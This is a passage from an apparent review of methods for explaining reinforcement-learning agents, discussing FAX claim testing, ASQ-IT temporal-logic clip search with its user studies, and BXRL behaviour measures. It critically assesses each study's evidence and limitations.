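Testing the claims more than doubled the share of correct predictions, while asking the model to reconsider its draft barely helped. The untested explanations were just as fluent, so readers could not have told from the quality of the writing which ones to trust.

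FAX and the benchmark both edit the state, which may favour FAX. If an explanation reports what the agent did after a particular edit, a prediction based on that edit is easy to get right. In a separate experiment on medical, criminal-justice and credit data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit to predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they don't mention doing so when they describe the Crafter benchmark. The predictions also differ between explanations, so some explanations may be tested on easier predictions than others. When a smaller language model wrote the predictions, FAX's score fell to 28 percent but was still the highest.

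Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people could predict the agent any better after reading the explanations.

Their experiment on medical and other data also shows how general knowledge can pass for an accurate explanation. A language model with no access to the classifier it was explaining scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for guessing. SySLLM's summaries could benefit in the same way, because a language model can guess that a trained agent will fetch the key before it goes to the door. Asking the model for a summary without captions would show how much it can guess. The researchers could also test SySLLM's claims by editing states, for example by placing the short-sighted agent in front of walls and recording which way it turns.

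### Asking for particular traces

Another way to reduce users' dependence on someone else's selection is to let them choose what to see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool of the same name for the motorway simulator and Frogger. The tool searches a library of recorded play for clips that match a user's description. Users use drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout.

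An expert first defines the terms in the menus, such as "lane 1" or "behind", and a program works out which of them apply to every recorded state. ASQ-IT then translates the request into a formula of temporal logic, a language for describing how things change over time. The example becomes

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4),

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step", and U means "until". The program reads each recording forwards until it reaches the end of a matching clip, then backwards to find the start. A search took about 0.2 seconds on average. The motorway menus allow 30,000 different requests.

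Specifying the end of a clip can hide failures. Suppose a car tries to cross from lane 1 to lane 4 a hundred times and succeeds ten times. Someone who asks for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4 sees only the ten successes. One participant in the user study added a final lane to their request to challenge the agent and perhaps see it crash. The experimenter had to explain that the clips would show only cases where the agent reached that lane. Specifying only the start could also have returned failed attempts.

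A request that returns no clips is also ambiguous, because the agent may never show the requested behavior or the library may not contain an example of it.

### Finding the cause of a fault

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. After about ten minutes of instruction, 38 people matched requests to videos and to written descriptions. They answered correctly about 90 percent of the time on four of the six questions and did better than guessing on the other two. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the constraints on the middle of a clip.

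In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for the cause of a fault that the researchers had built into a car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, when a different policy took over and tried to cause collisions. After watching two videos of the fault, the students suggested possible causes. Eight of them then investigated with ASQ-IT, and the other five could browse 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. A final answer scored 3 points if exactly right and 1 if partly right. First suggestions could also score 2 if the exact cause was one of several suggested.

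| System | Students | Score before investigating | Score after | Exactly right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The ASQ-IT group improved and the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group got worse, but the sample is too small to show that ASQ-IT caused the difference. If five of the 13 students would have found the exact cause with either system, a random split would put at least four of them in the ASQ-IT group 32 percent of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group also started with better suggestions. Three of its five members had 2 points because their suggestions included the right answer. They then had to choose one suggestion, so their scores could only rise to 3 or fall.

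The students' comments and behaviour are better evidence that making requests helps with this task. To reject a suspected cause, someone has to find a case where the cause is present but the fault doesn't follow. Students with ASQ-IT could ask for such cases. One student with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV complained that even a hundred more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help, because they needed evidence against their idea. Students in this group also found that clips often showed the moments near a crash but not what led up to it.

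ASQ-IT was well suited to this fault because its menus included "lane 2" and "above". They had no option for speed, so a fault that appeared only above a certain speed would have been much harder to isolate. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression of an agent, then using ASQ-IT to investigate particular behaviour.

### Measuring how strongly an agent does something

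Even a well-chosen set of clips can't show that an agent does something too often if each instance looks normal. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays the same song for 10 percent of requests. The song itself is fine, and five randomly chosen examples would include it only 41 percent of the time.

They propose defining a behaviour as a number calculated from the policy. A behaviour measure is any function

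m: Π → ℝ,

where Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A higher value of m(π) means that policy π shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, their example is the average value of

1 − π(slow down | o)

over a fixed set of observations o in which the car is close to the one in front. If a policy slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such situations, its tailgating score is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4. A clip of the third situation could illustrate tailgating, but the score can be compared with those of other policies or tracked during training.

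The formula also shows how easily a measure can fail to capture what it is meant to. It gives the same score to a car that changes lanes to avoid the one in front and a car that keeps following closely, because neither slows down.

Rachum and colleagues also define a measure of collision-prone driving. They picked six situations in a motorway simulator in which the agent had turned left, turned right or sped up and crashed two steps later. The measure is the average probability that a policy takes the same action as the agent did in those situations. It does not measure how often a policy crashes, because a careful policy might never get into these situations and a reckless one might usually crash in others.

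Choosing the situations is the main difficulty, as Rachum and colleagues acknowledge. If a measure of overtaking places the next car 20 metres ahead, a policy that pulls out at 10 metres will seem not to overtake. A policy's choices may also be meaningless in situations it never reaches. Because overtaking requires several actions in sequence, a good measure has to combine several situations.

A behaviour measure does not explain why an agent behaves a certain way. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted to explain a high or low score, for instance by identifying the training experiences that raised it, but they do not implement any explanation method. Their paper provides no evidence that such explanations would help anyone understand or predict an agent.
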